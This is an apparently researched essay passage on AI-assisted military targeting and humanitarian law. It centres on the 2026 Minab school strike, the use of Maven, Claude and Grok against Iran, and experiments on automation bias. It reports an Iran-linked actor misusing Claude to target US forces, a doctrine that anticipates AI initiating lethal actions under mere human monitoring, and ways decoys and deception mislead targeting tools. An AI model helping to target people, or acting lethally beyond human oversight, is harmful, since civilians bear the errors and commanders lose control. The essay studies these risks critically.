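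| Front line between uniformed armies | Few, mostly residents who stayed | Uniforms, armour and trenches | Smoke, mud, snow, captured vehicles | Strong evidence, with a check for wounded or surrendering soldiers |
| City where fighters wear no uniform | Nearly everyone | Hardly at all, unless someone is fighting | Habits that change as people flee or return | A lead for further investigation |

These conditions are typical, but a commander can't assume they hold just because of the type of setting. A narrow strait may carry tankers, ferries and fishing boats as well as patrol boats, and a ship that isn't transmitting its identity may only have a faulty transmitter. The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down carried more people than live in many villages. Behind a front line, ammunition lorries share the road with bread vans and families in borrowed trucks. A tool that recognises lorries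 perfectly in the trenches may be no help five kilometres back, where soldiers and civilians drive the same model.

Settings also change during a campaign. Residents may leave a district in the first week and return in the third because the shelters have no water. A place can also change within an hour. On 1 September 2026, US strikes hit a wedding in Kuhestak, an Iranian coastal town of about 3,000 people, and killed five civilians, according to Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. The United States said its target was a nearby communications tower. Truthout does not report any role for AI. A check made the previous day could have located the tower but could not have shown the wedding guests.

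### The Minab school strike

The deadliest known case of an outdated target file in the 2026 war happened about 31 miles north of Kuhestak. On Saturday 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab while classes were in session. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

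The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that had once belonged to the compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances appear to have separated the school from the base, according to commercial satellite images cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Archived copies of the school's website also confirm that the school stood beside the compound, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.

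An Iranian-American journalist told Fox News, in *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, that the pupils were children of the IRGC's naval personnel. Even if so, sailors' children are civilians, and teaching them does not make a school a military objective. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* reports that UN investigators found no evidence of military use.

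Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* reported Amnesty International's finding that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures inside the compound. If all 12 were lawful targets, the attackers were right about 12 of 13 buildings, or 92%. The other building was full of children, so the percentage of buildings correctly targeted is a very poor measure of the harm.

Accounts of the attack differ. Orenstein describes three missiles in rapid succession, while the Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawks, long-range American cruise missiles, struck the building and its grounds. Fox News mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. The interval matters legally because a commander can hardly cancel a second missile that arrives seconds after the first, but 40 minutes might have been long enough to see children outside and call off the next strike.

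The death tolls also differ. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva first said that 150 students had died, a figure Reuters could not confirm. Fox News reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths. UN human rights experts initially spoke of at least 165 schoolgirls, and later UN communications of at least 168 people, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. In early April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down into 120 students, 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, cites independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

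The two later counts are probably the most reliable, because they are close to each other and the prosecutor's is itemised. The journalist who spoke to Fox News was suspicious early on because local people mentioned 65 dead boys at what the press was calling a girls' school. But the prosecutor's list includes 73 boys and 47 girls, so the press had probably described the school wrongly.

### What have the investigations found?

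The Pentagon has known for months that its own forces were probably responsible. Within days of the attack, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought so. Later in March, a preliminary inquiry concluded that the United States had fired the missile by mistake while attacking the base. According to a press report on that inquiry, quoted in the Lawyers, Guns and Money blog post *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026), officers at US Central Command (Centcom) created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

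Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom. Its progress is unclear. In July, *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of a CNN report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, said the final phase had not begun after months of delay. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Both could be true if the Pentagon had finished collecting facts but never authorised the last stage. By mid-October it still had not released a report, and its officials intended to wait until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. So the public knows about the investigation mainly through unnamed officials.

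Those officials told the Los Angeles Times that intelligence staff had identified the site as military years earlier and never corrected the entry in the main database. They said an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. They also said that Hegseth had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised questions about the school.

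In September a UN fact-finding mission went further than the preliminary inquiry. After interviewing 73 people and examining images and videos, it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime, The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reported. This standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The mission said that US forces had acted recklessly and that the failure to update the target data and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

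Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes the mission's conclusion that the "school was the intended point of impact", which rests partly on the repeated hits. The hits are good evidence that someone aimed at the building, but they don't show that this person knew it was a school, because an attacker who believed an old file would have aimed at the same spot.

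Recklessness therefore depends on what the people who approved the strike knew. The analyst's note from 2019 is weak evidence of that, since they may never have seen it. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence on targets in Iran. If the Pentagon's files confirm this, it would be much more damaging than the note, because it would show that the commanders knew of the risk and went ahead. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

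It is easier to show that the United States breached the duty to verify, because that requires no proof of recklessness. Orenstein argues that failing to keep current, verified intelligence on a fixed site, in an area where the enemy could not prevent observation, itself violates Article 57. The same duty binds the United States under customary international law. Orenstein seems right on the published evidence, since commercial satellite images showed a playground.

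### Has anyone established a role for AI?

No published official finding establishes that AI caused or contributed to the Minab strike. The strongest evidence that it did comes from officials who described the unreleased investigation to the Los Angeles Times. They said that staff fed the site's old classification into Maven, Palantir's targeting and command software, and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. They also said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying errors in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

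By the officials' account, people had made the wrong entry years before and Maven passed it on. None of this suggests that a model mistook the school for a barracks in an image. An army with paper files could have made the same mistake. The software may have added false reassurance, if each officer assumed that a program had already looked for old data. That would be over-reliance on a function the tool may not have had, and a commander can prevent it by asking what the tool checks.

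Other sources add less evidence about whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that an AI expert, testifying in a case brought by victims' families, said a senior Pentagon official had acknowledged using Maven in the war. That does not show how Maven was used, if at all, on this target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The warning fits the officials' account of Minab but cannot confirm it. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* asks investigators to examine how AI may have been used in gathering intelligence,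 choosing targets and taking precautions, which only the Pentagon has the records to answer fully.

### Why old lists need fresh checks

The same features that can make a fixed target seem easiest to verify can also make an old file on it more dangerous. The target can't drive away, analysts may have studied it for years, and the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Staff need only a building's coordinates to attack it, and those stay correct after the soldiers have left and a school has moved in. A lorry is less exposed to this error because someone has to find it on the day of the attack, and will probably see what is around it.

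Even a perfect list goes out of date. Suppose an army correctly identifies 1,000 military buildings, and each year 1% of those still in military use change to civilian use. After ten years, about 96 entries are wrong. If analysts check every entry once a year and remove those that have changed, no more than about 10 are wrong at any time. The real rate may be higher or lower and probably varies by country, and an army can't learn it without rechecking its list.

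The legal duty is stricter when commanders have more time, because more checks become feasible. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare each site with a recent image, fifty analysts can check all 1,000 in five hours. An army that plans an opening attack over several days would struggle to explain why it could not spare those hours. Before Minab, an order for an overwhelming first-day assault shortened the schedule, but the evidence of a school had been visible for about eight years, so staff could have corrected the entry long before anyone set a date for the war.

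Checking a target again also requires new evidence. If one program takes its label from a database and another confirms that the label matches the database, both can repeat any old mistake in it. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that, since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify a target. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. This could help, but a function that searched only the main database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, which was in another system.

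For the warehouse at the edge of town, the staff would need an image from this week, preferably taken at the same time of day as the planned attack, and the date when someone last confirmed what the building was used for. If that was ten years ago, a high score from the tool doesn't update the information.

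## Does a capable adversary change what is acceptable?

The best argument for relying heavily on an AI tool is that some enemies can launch missiles faster than people can assess them. A commander who insists on checking each missile may lose the town she is defending. The law seems to allow such reliance, because Article 57 requires only feasible checks, and a ten-minute check is not feasible if the missile will land in three minutes.

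Soldiers often describe combat as a race through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a phrase from US Air Force colonel John Boyd. Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that whoever completes the loop fastest has the advantage. Opponents are trying to speed up too. According to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, an Iran-linked actor used Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, to try to target US naval forces.

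### Forty missiles and forty buildings

Suppose a radar shows 40 objects that the software labels as incoming missiles, and the crew has 180 seconds to decide which to intercept. An operator needs 15 seconds to look at each object and accept or reject its label, so one operator can review 12. For the other 28, the crew must either trust the software or hold fire.

Some of this shortfall is avoidable. Reviewing all 40 tracks takes 600 seconds, so four operators could do it if the commander had trained them and given them screens beforehand. A lone operator could also divide her time unequally. If 30 of the tracks follow a steep, fast path that no aircraft could fly, she can leave those to the software and spend 18 seconds on each of the other ten. Giving every track 4.5 seconds would be worse, because she would hardly have time to do more than press a button, let alone disagree with the label.

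Relying heavily on AI seems lawful for the 30 steep tracks because almost nothing civilian could produce them, a human check would add little, and delay could kill the people below. Patriot's automatic mode suits this situation, though it performed badly when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

The same software could also give the same headquarters a list of 40 buildings to bomb. At 15 seconds each, one reviewer would finish in ten minutes, but she has no reason to be that quick. She could spend half an hour on each building and finish in 20 hours, or share the list with three colleagues and finish in five hours. If the headquarters allows only 180 seconds for the whole list, the headquarters has set that limit, not the enemy.

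Both lists could come from a war against the same enemy, even in the same hour. To justify a quick approval, a commander therefore has to show how the enemy shortened the time available to assess that target, not just that the enemy is dangerous.

### Who sets the pace?

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, draws a similar distinction. It accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances but argues that a party should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" that it later uses as an excuse. If an army had less time for verification because it chose an AI-enabled method, it was still obliged to take the precautions it skipped.

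One could object that the usual definition of "feasible" covers all circumstances ruling at the time, whoever caused them. An officer whose headquarters gives her 90 seconds to approve a target has only 90 seconds. But Article 57 also binds those who plan attacks. The officer may have done everything she could, while the planner who set that limit had weeks to choose a different one. Human Rights Watch supports its view with an article by Dorsey and Bo, not a court ruling. The wording of Article 57 makes the view persuasive, but a court could still disagree.

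A simple way to tell who set the pace is to ask what another ten minutes of checking would cost.

| Target | Likely result of a ten-minute delay | Who sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in flight | It lands | The enemy |
| Mobile launcher preparing to fire | It fires or drives away | Mostly the enemy |
| Headquarters, once bombing has begun nearby | The officers may leave | The attacker, who chose when to begin |
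| Warehouse or barracks | Usually nothing | The attacker |

Moving fast isn't unlawful in itself. An attacker may want to hit hundreds of sites at once so that the enemy can't hit back. That was a real concern in Iran, which launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days of the 2026 war, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Each launcher US forces destroyed on the ground left fewer weapons to intercept. But a surprise attack requires only that the bombs arrive together, so staff can still check the files on fixed sites beforehand.

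Even when the enemy sets the pace, the law gives a commander less freedom than the argument from speed suggests. The word "feasible" limits how much checking she must do, but it does not lower the degree of certainty she needs before attacking. Suppose enemy air defences have shot down the drone that was going to watch the warehouse. She no longer has to watch it, but she may not bomb it without reasonable grounds to believe that it holds attack drones. Intercepting the steep tracks is defensible mainly because the evidence is strong without a human check.

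### Do the enemy's own violations matter?

A capable adversary may also ignore the rules. Lyngaas notes that potential US adversaries place much less emphasis on avoiding civilian casualties. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* asserts that China and Russia have no qualms about letting AI replace human decision-makers. If so, a force that waits for human approval may act more slowly than its adversary.

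Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one party's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. The civilians under attack did not commit the violations and usually can't stop them. If a commander's duties lapsed whenever the enemy broke its own, each side could cite the other's latest attack to justify its own, and civilians would soon have no protection. The ICRC also considers it customary law that a state's duty to respect IHL doesn't depend on reciprocity, which extends the principle to states outside the treaty.

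Some states have kept a narrow exception for reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to force an enemy to stop its own violations. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to take such measures if an enemy seriously and deliberately attacked British civilians. It must first give a formal warning, and the decision must be made at the highest level of government, not by a commander reviewing a target nomination.

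The enemy's conduct can still change the facts. If soldiers fire rockets from a schoolyard, the school may become a military objective, but the commander must verify that they are doing so and count any children inside when she judges proportionality. The enemy's use of some schools is weak evidence that it is using another. A tool that learnt from earlier cases might nevertheless give every school in the region a higher score, and a commander who relied on that score would be reversing the presumption in Article 52(3).

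### Jamming and deception

A capable adversary also has good reason to attack the information a tool depends on. It can jam radio links and satellite navigation, so data arrive late or not at all. It can set out decoys, disguise its vehicles or send false radio traffic. If it gets into the computers, it can alter the stored data.

Deception is more dangerous than jamming, which often leaves a gap that somebody can notice, because a deceived tool may produce a confident answer from false data. Human Rights Watch warns that incomplete or contaminated data can make a tool's inferences unreliable without any sign on the user's screen.

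Suppose a region contains 20 missile launchers and 2,000 civilian lorries. At first the tool finds 18 of the launchers and wrongly marks 2 of the lorries as launchers. The enemy then disguises its launchers as lorries.

| Conditions | Launchers marked | Civilian lorries marked | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Disguise, same threshold | 6 | 2 | 25% |
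| Disguise, lower threshold | 18 | 60 | 77% |

The disguise hides 12 launchers. If the staff lower the threshold to find them again, they also mark 58 more civilian lorries. The enemy hasn't touched those lorries, but their drivers are in much greater danger.

Decoys can also worsen the shortage of time. If the enemy adds 20 cheap decoys to its 40 missiles, reviewing every track takes 900 seconds instead of 600, and the crew still has only 180. The crew will want the software's help more, even though its labels have become less reliable.

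A court would have to take the adversary's capabilities into account. Under the Galić test, a report of decoys in the area is part of the information that a commander must reasonably use. Once she has that report, she can't rely on the tool's error rate from last month. She may also have less time to check the tool's output when she has more reason to doubt it.

The war in Ukraine offers some evidence, since both sides use AI and jam each other heavily. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, software on board can keep following the target, so jamming gives armies a reason to rely more on machines. But jamming also cuts off the person who might have noticed a mistake. This evidence is about guiding weapons and reveals little about how accurately headquarters software picks targets under jamming. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing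 a tool meant for another. That caution applies to the battlefield data that Ukraine opened to its allies' AI models in 2026, because a tool that copes with Russian jamming may not recognise another army's decoys.

### The April 2026 US doctrine

The Pentagon now uses the argument from speed in its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. It approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know its contents only from Bloomberg's review, reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

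In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon expects to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, and to increase the tempo of operations.

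In the same document, the Pentagon concedes that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It tells forces to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and warns in an appendix that automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tool they use.

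None of this authorises a commander to skip a check today. The passage on autonomous systems is about the future and says only that they "may" be necessary, and doctrine can't override IHL. But the reasoning confuses the speed an adversary imposes with the speed a military chooses. The Pentagon treats the speed of future war as something its forces will have to cope with, and it also wants to use AI to make war faster. An adversary could make the same argument about the United States. If each side treats the other's acceleration as a reason to drop human checks, both can claim that they had no choice.

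The revision also describes how AI could quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate them. This would be useful against a crude decoy that looks right in a photograph but gives off no heat, and less useful against an enemy that has worked to fool both the camera and the thermal sensor.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The largest known test of high-speed decision support began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that reportedly passed on the outdated entry for the Minab school. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite images or drone video, and each appears in a yellow box. The user selects one and compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time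 to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result without leaving the program.

According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Claude was added to the system in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

Officials have published several counts of targets. The table turns each into an average pace.

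| Period | Targets | Average per day | Average gap between targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 12 days or so | More than 5,500 | About 460 | About 3 minutes |
| An unspecified 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 | About 3 minutes |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 | About 4 minutes |

An article in War on the Rocks concludes from the first day's total that each targeting decision got roughly 86 seconds. That would be true only if one team handled every target in turn and started on the day of the attack. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each target, and staff could have prepared the files on fixed sites months earlier. No public account gives the number of reviewers or the time they spent, so the reviews may have been shorter or much longer than 86 seconds.

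Officials insist that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to Lyngaas. Both statements may be accurate, but neither shows how much time or information the people making the decisions had.

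Accounts of Claude's role differ. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), relaying the Washington Post's unnamed sources, says that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. A source who spoke to CBS News said Claude had a smaller role, mainly sifting and summarising intelligence reports while people did the targeting. Both accounts could describe the same work. If Claude summarises 200 reports and puts a certain radar station at the top, one person might call that summarising and another might call it nominating a target.

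The Pentagon has also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, quotes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that Maven's "frontier workflows" enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he credited Grok with greater efficiency. His statement defended xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its data centre, so he had reason to stress how much the military needs the company. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* notes that he didn't identify any of the targets.

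That statement, as quoted, says only that the workflows "enabled" the strikes. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) goes further, reporting that Grok generated the 2,000 targets. It also reports about 5,000 targets within 96 hours early in the campaign, which is hard to reconcile with Cooper's total of just over 5,500 after 12 days unless the pace then fell sharply or the counts cover different things.

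Usage figures don't settle the matter either. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. The increase could reflect target nominations, fuel schedules or news summaries, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples. The White House claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate, while Klare notes that news media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

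In September, three senators called for inspectors general to investigate reported AI failures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* says that one case involved a military operation, since aborted, that was allegedly based on false AI-generated information in an intelligence report. The material the senators released does not establish that this happened.

### What do armies do with the time they save?

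Supporters of these tools argue that speed and care are compatible. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On a ten-hour shift, that leaves about 18 minutes for analysis. If software cuts the gathering to one hour, an analyst has nine hours left and can study the same targets for 30 times as long. Stanley likewise said, in a conference speech covered by Breaking Defense, that people and machines that check each other should make fewer mistakes than either alone.

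But the headquarters could instead give the analyst 30 times as many targets. Most of the gains that officials and analysts advertise are of this kind. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in how many targets US forces could strike in a day. It also quotes an assessment that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, each would get 24 person-hours. Much of the older cell's work was surely drudgery, but some of those people could also have noticed mistakes.

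Dorsey and Bo argue that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort human oversight. Woodcock and Dorsey add that people verify, doubt and make legal assessments during the delays that armies try to remove. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff who does not oppose military technology, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

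The critics have better evidence that the danger exists than that AI has already made targeting worse. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, discusses Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. Journalists identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting, but his death does not show that the AI caused the error. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm. This finding counts against the claim that such tools make war safer, but it does not prove that they make war more dangerous.

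It is also unclear how much the speed achieved in Iran. According to DefenseScoop, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90% since the war began. If fast strikes on launchers caused even part of that fall, they protected many people. The next day, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces then struck about 7,500 more targets in four weeks. Iran was still attacking US forces in November. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Under the proportionality rule, a commander has to say what military advantage destroying this target at this time will bring, and she can't count speed itself as an advantage.

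Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the legal standard will shift. If every headquarters approves targets in a minute, a court asking what a reasonable commander would have done may start to regard a minute as normal. This could happen because "reasonable" and "feasible" take some of their meaning from practice. Judges could resist the shift by asking what checks were possible before the army chose its pace, instead of what armies usually do at that pace.

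The article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI to challenge target recommendations as well as to produce them. This could help if the program challenging the recommendations had separate data, though someone would still need time to consider its objections. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, spending 15 minutes on each target would require 250 people reviewing at once, while 20 reviewers would have 72 seconds per target.

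## Do commanders trust these tools as much as they deserve?

Extra time to review a target helps only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias leads her to accept a wrong label despite other evidence that should have raised doubt, and algorithm aversion leads her to reject a correct one even though the tool is better than the human alternative. Legal writers on decision support worry mostly about automation bias. The few experiments with military personnel support that worry less than one might expect, but they leave out the conditions in which automation bias seems most likely.

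### How do researchers measure reliance?

Asking people how much they trust a tool doesn't show whether they use it well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with her, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. Counting how often people follow the advice isn't much better, because an officer who approves everything from a tool that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without telling good recommendations from bad ones.

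In 20 of the 22 studies, therefore, a person gave her own answer, saw the advice, and then kept or changed her answer. The researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell whether a change was an improvement. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly.

Suppose a tool disagrees with an officer about 20 vehicles and is right about 10 of them. If she switches to the tool's answer 10 times, she may have used good judgement, accepting 8 of its correct answers and 2 of its wrong ones. She may also have tossed a coin each time and accepted 5 of each. She changes her mind 50% of the time in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which of the tool's answers were correct.

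### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

The main military experiment grew out of an earlier one with civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those with the strongest AI background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. But only 25 of the 9,000 could answer both of the survey's factual questions about AI, so the results are weak evidence about experts.

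For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of extra credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants identified each aircraft from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained for such conditions or that it was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

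| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Share of those rounds in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of those rounds recorded as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

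The last row is the most useful because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, skill in practice, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, but the two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown this difference.

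It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and teaching about AI helped, but concede they can't prove it. Their adjusted analysis found no detectable effect of AI knowledge. The cadets also took the test three years later, all attended one American academy, and were mostly men, while the public group came from nine countries and was mostly women. The public also barely did better than guessing during practice. Taking advice is often sensible for someone who is guessing, and the statistical adjustment for skill may not completely remove that difference.

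The 44% figure is probably weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because it seems to include many cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answers. The AI's advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or some 258. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, they already agreed with about 199 of those 258 pieces of advice. That leaves about 59 that they could have rejected, yet the study recorded 229 rejections. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

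The experiment may also understate automation bias. About half the advice was wrong, a far higher error rate than an army would knowingly accept in a tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer whose tool has been right 95 times in a row may well check the next output less carefully than the cadets did.

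The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the tool raised no alarm. Officials described something closer to this at Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. The family above the warehouse could die because of the same kind of error, since nothing on the screen shows that they are there.

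### Israeli personnel and human analysts

The strongest evidence against widespread automation bias comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of a real AI targeting tool and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

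In Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI tool. The gap was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and more detailed information removed it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

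These participants were much closer to real users than the cadets and civilians who sorted aircraft. But preferring a human source is a mistake only if the tool is at least as good. An officer who must approve a strike that will probably kill civilians may reasonably want someone she can question. The added detail may have helped participants judge the recommendation, as the researchers believe, or it may only have made them more comfortable with it. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that interventions improved appropriate reliance, five found that they worsened it and six found no clear effect.

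The Israeli results seem to clash with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. Both could be true, since the pressures in a wartime targeting cell differ from those in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues add that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation that wrote them is at fault. An officer who approves names quickly on orders may seriously doubt every one. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about the Israeli results, which come from a single study with clear limitations.

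Some personnel may ignore a tool, in which case making it more accurate won't save anyone. In 2024, researchers in Canberra had participants in simulated battlefield scenarios choose whether to shoot, some with software that labels objects on a screen and some without (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*). The Australian Army Research Centre's article about the experiments, *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield?*, notes that both optimists and pessimists assume soldiers will pay attention to such tools, and says this assumption needs closer scrutiny.

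### Does officers' trust depend on how an army uses AI?

Surveys show what makes AI more acceptable to officers, but they can't show whether officers catch errors. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train the people who may become generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short scenarios in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology in a large war. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

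Officers' trust varied with a system's purpose and with how much control humans had. It averaged 0.68 for collecting intelligence and was lower for strikes. It also averaged 0.68 when people and machines shared control, compared with 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was a strike. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

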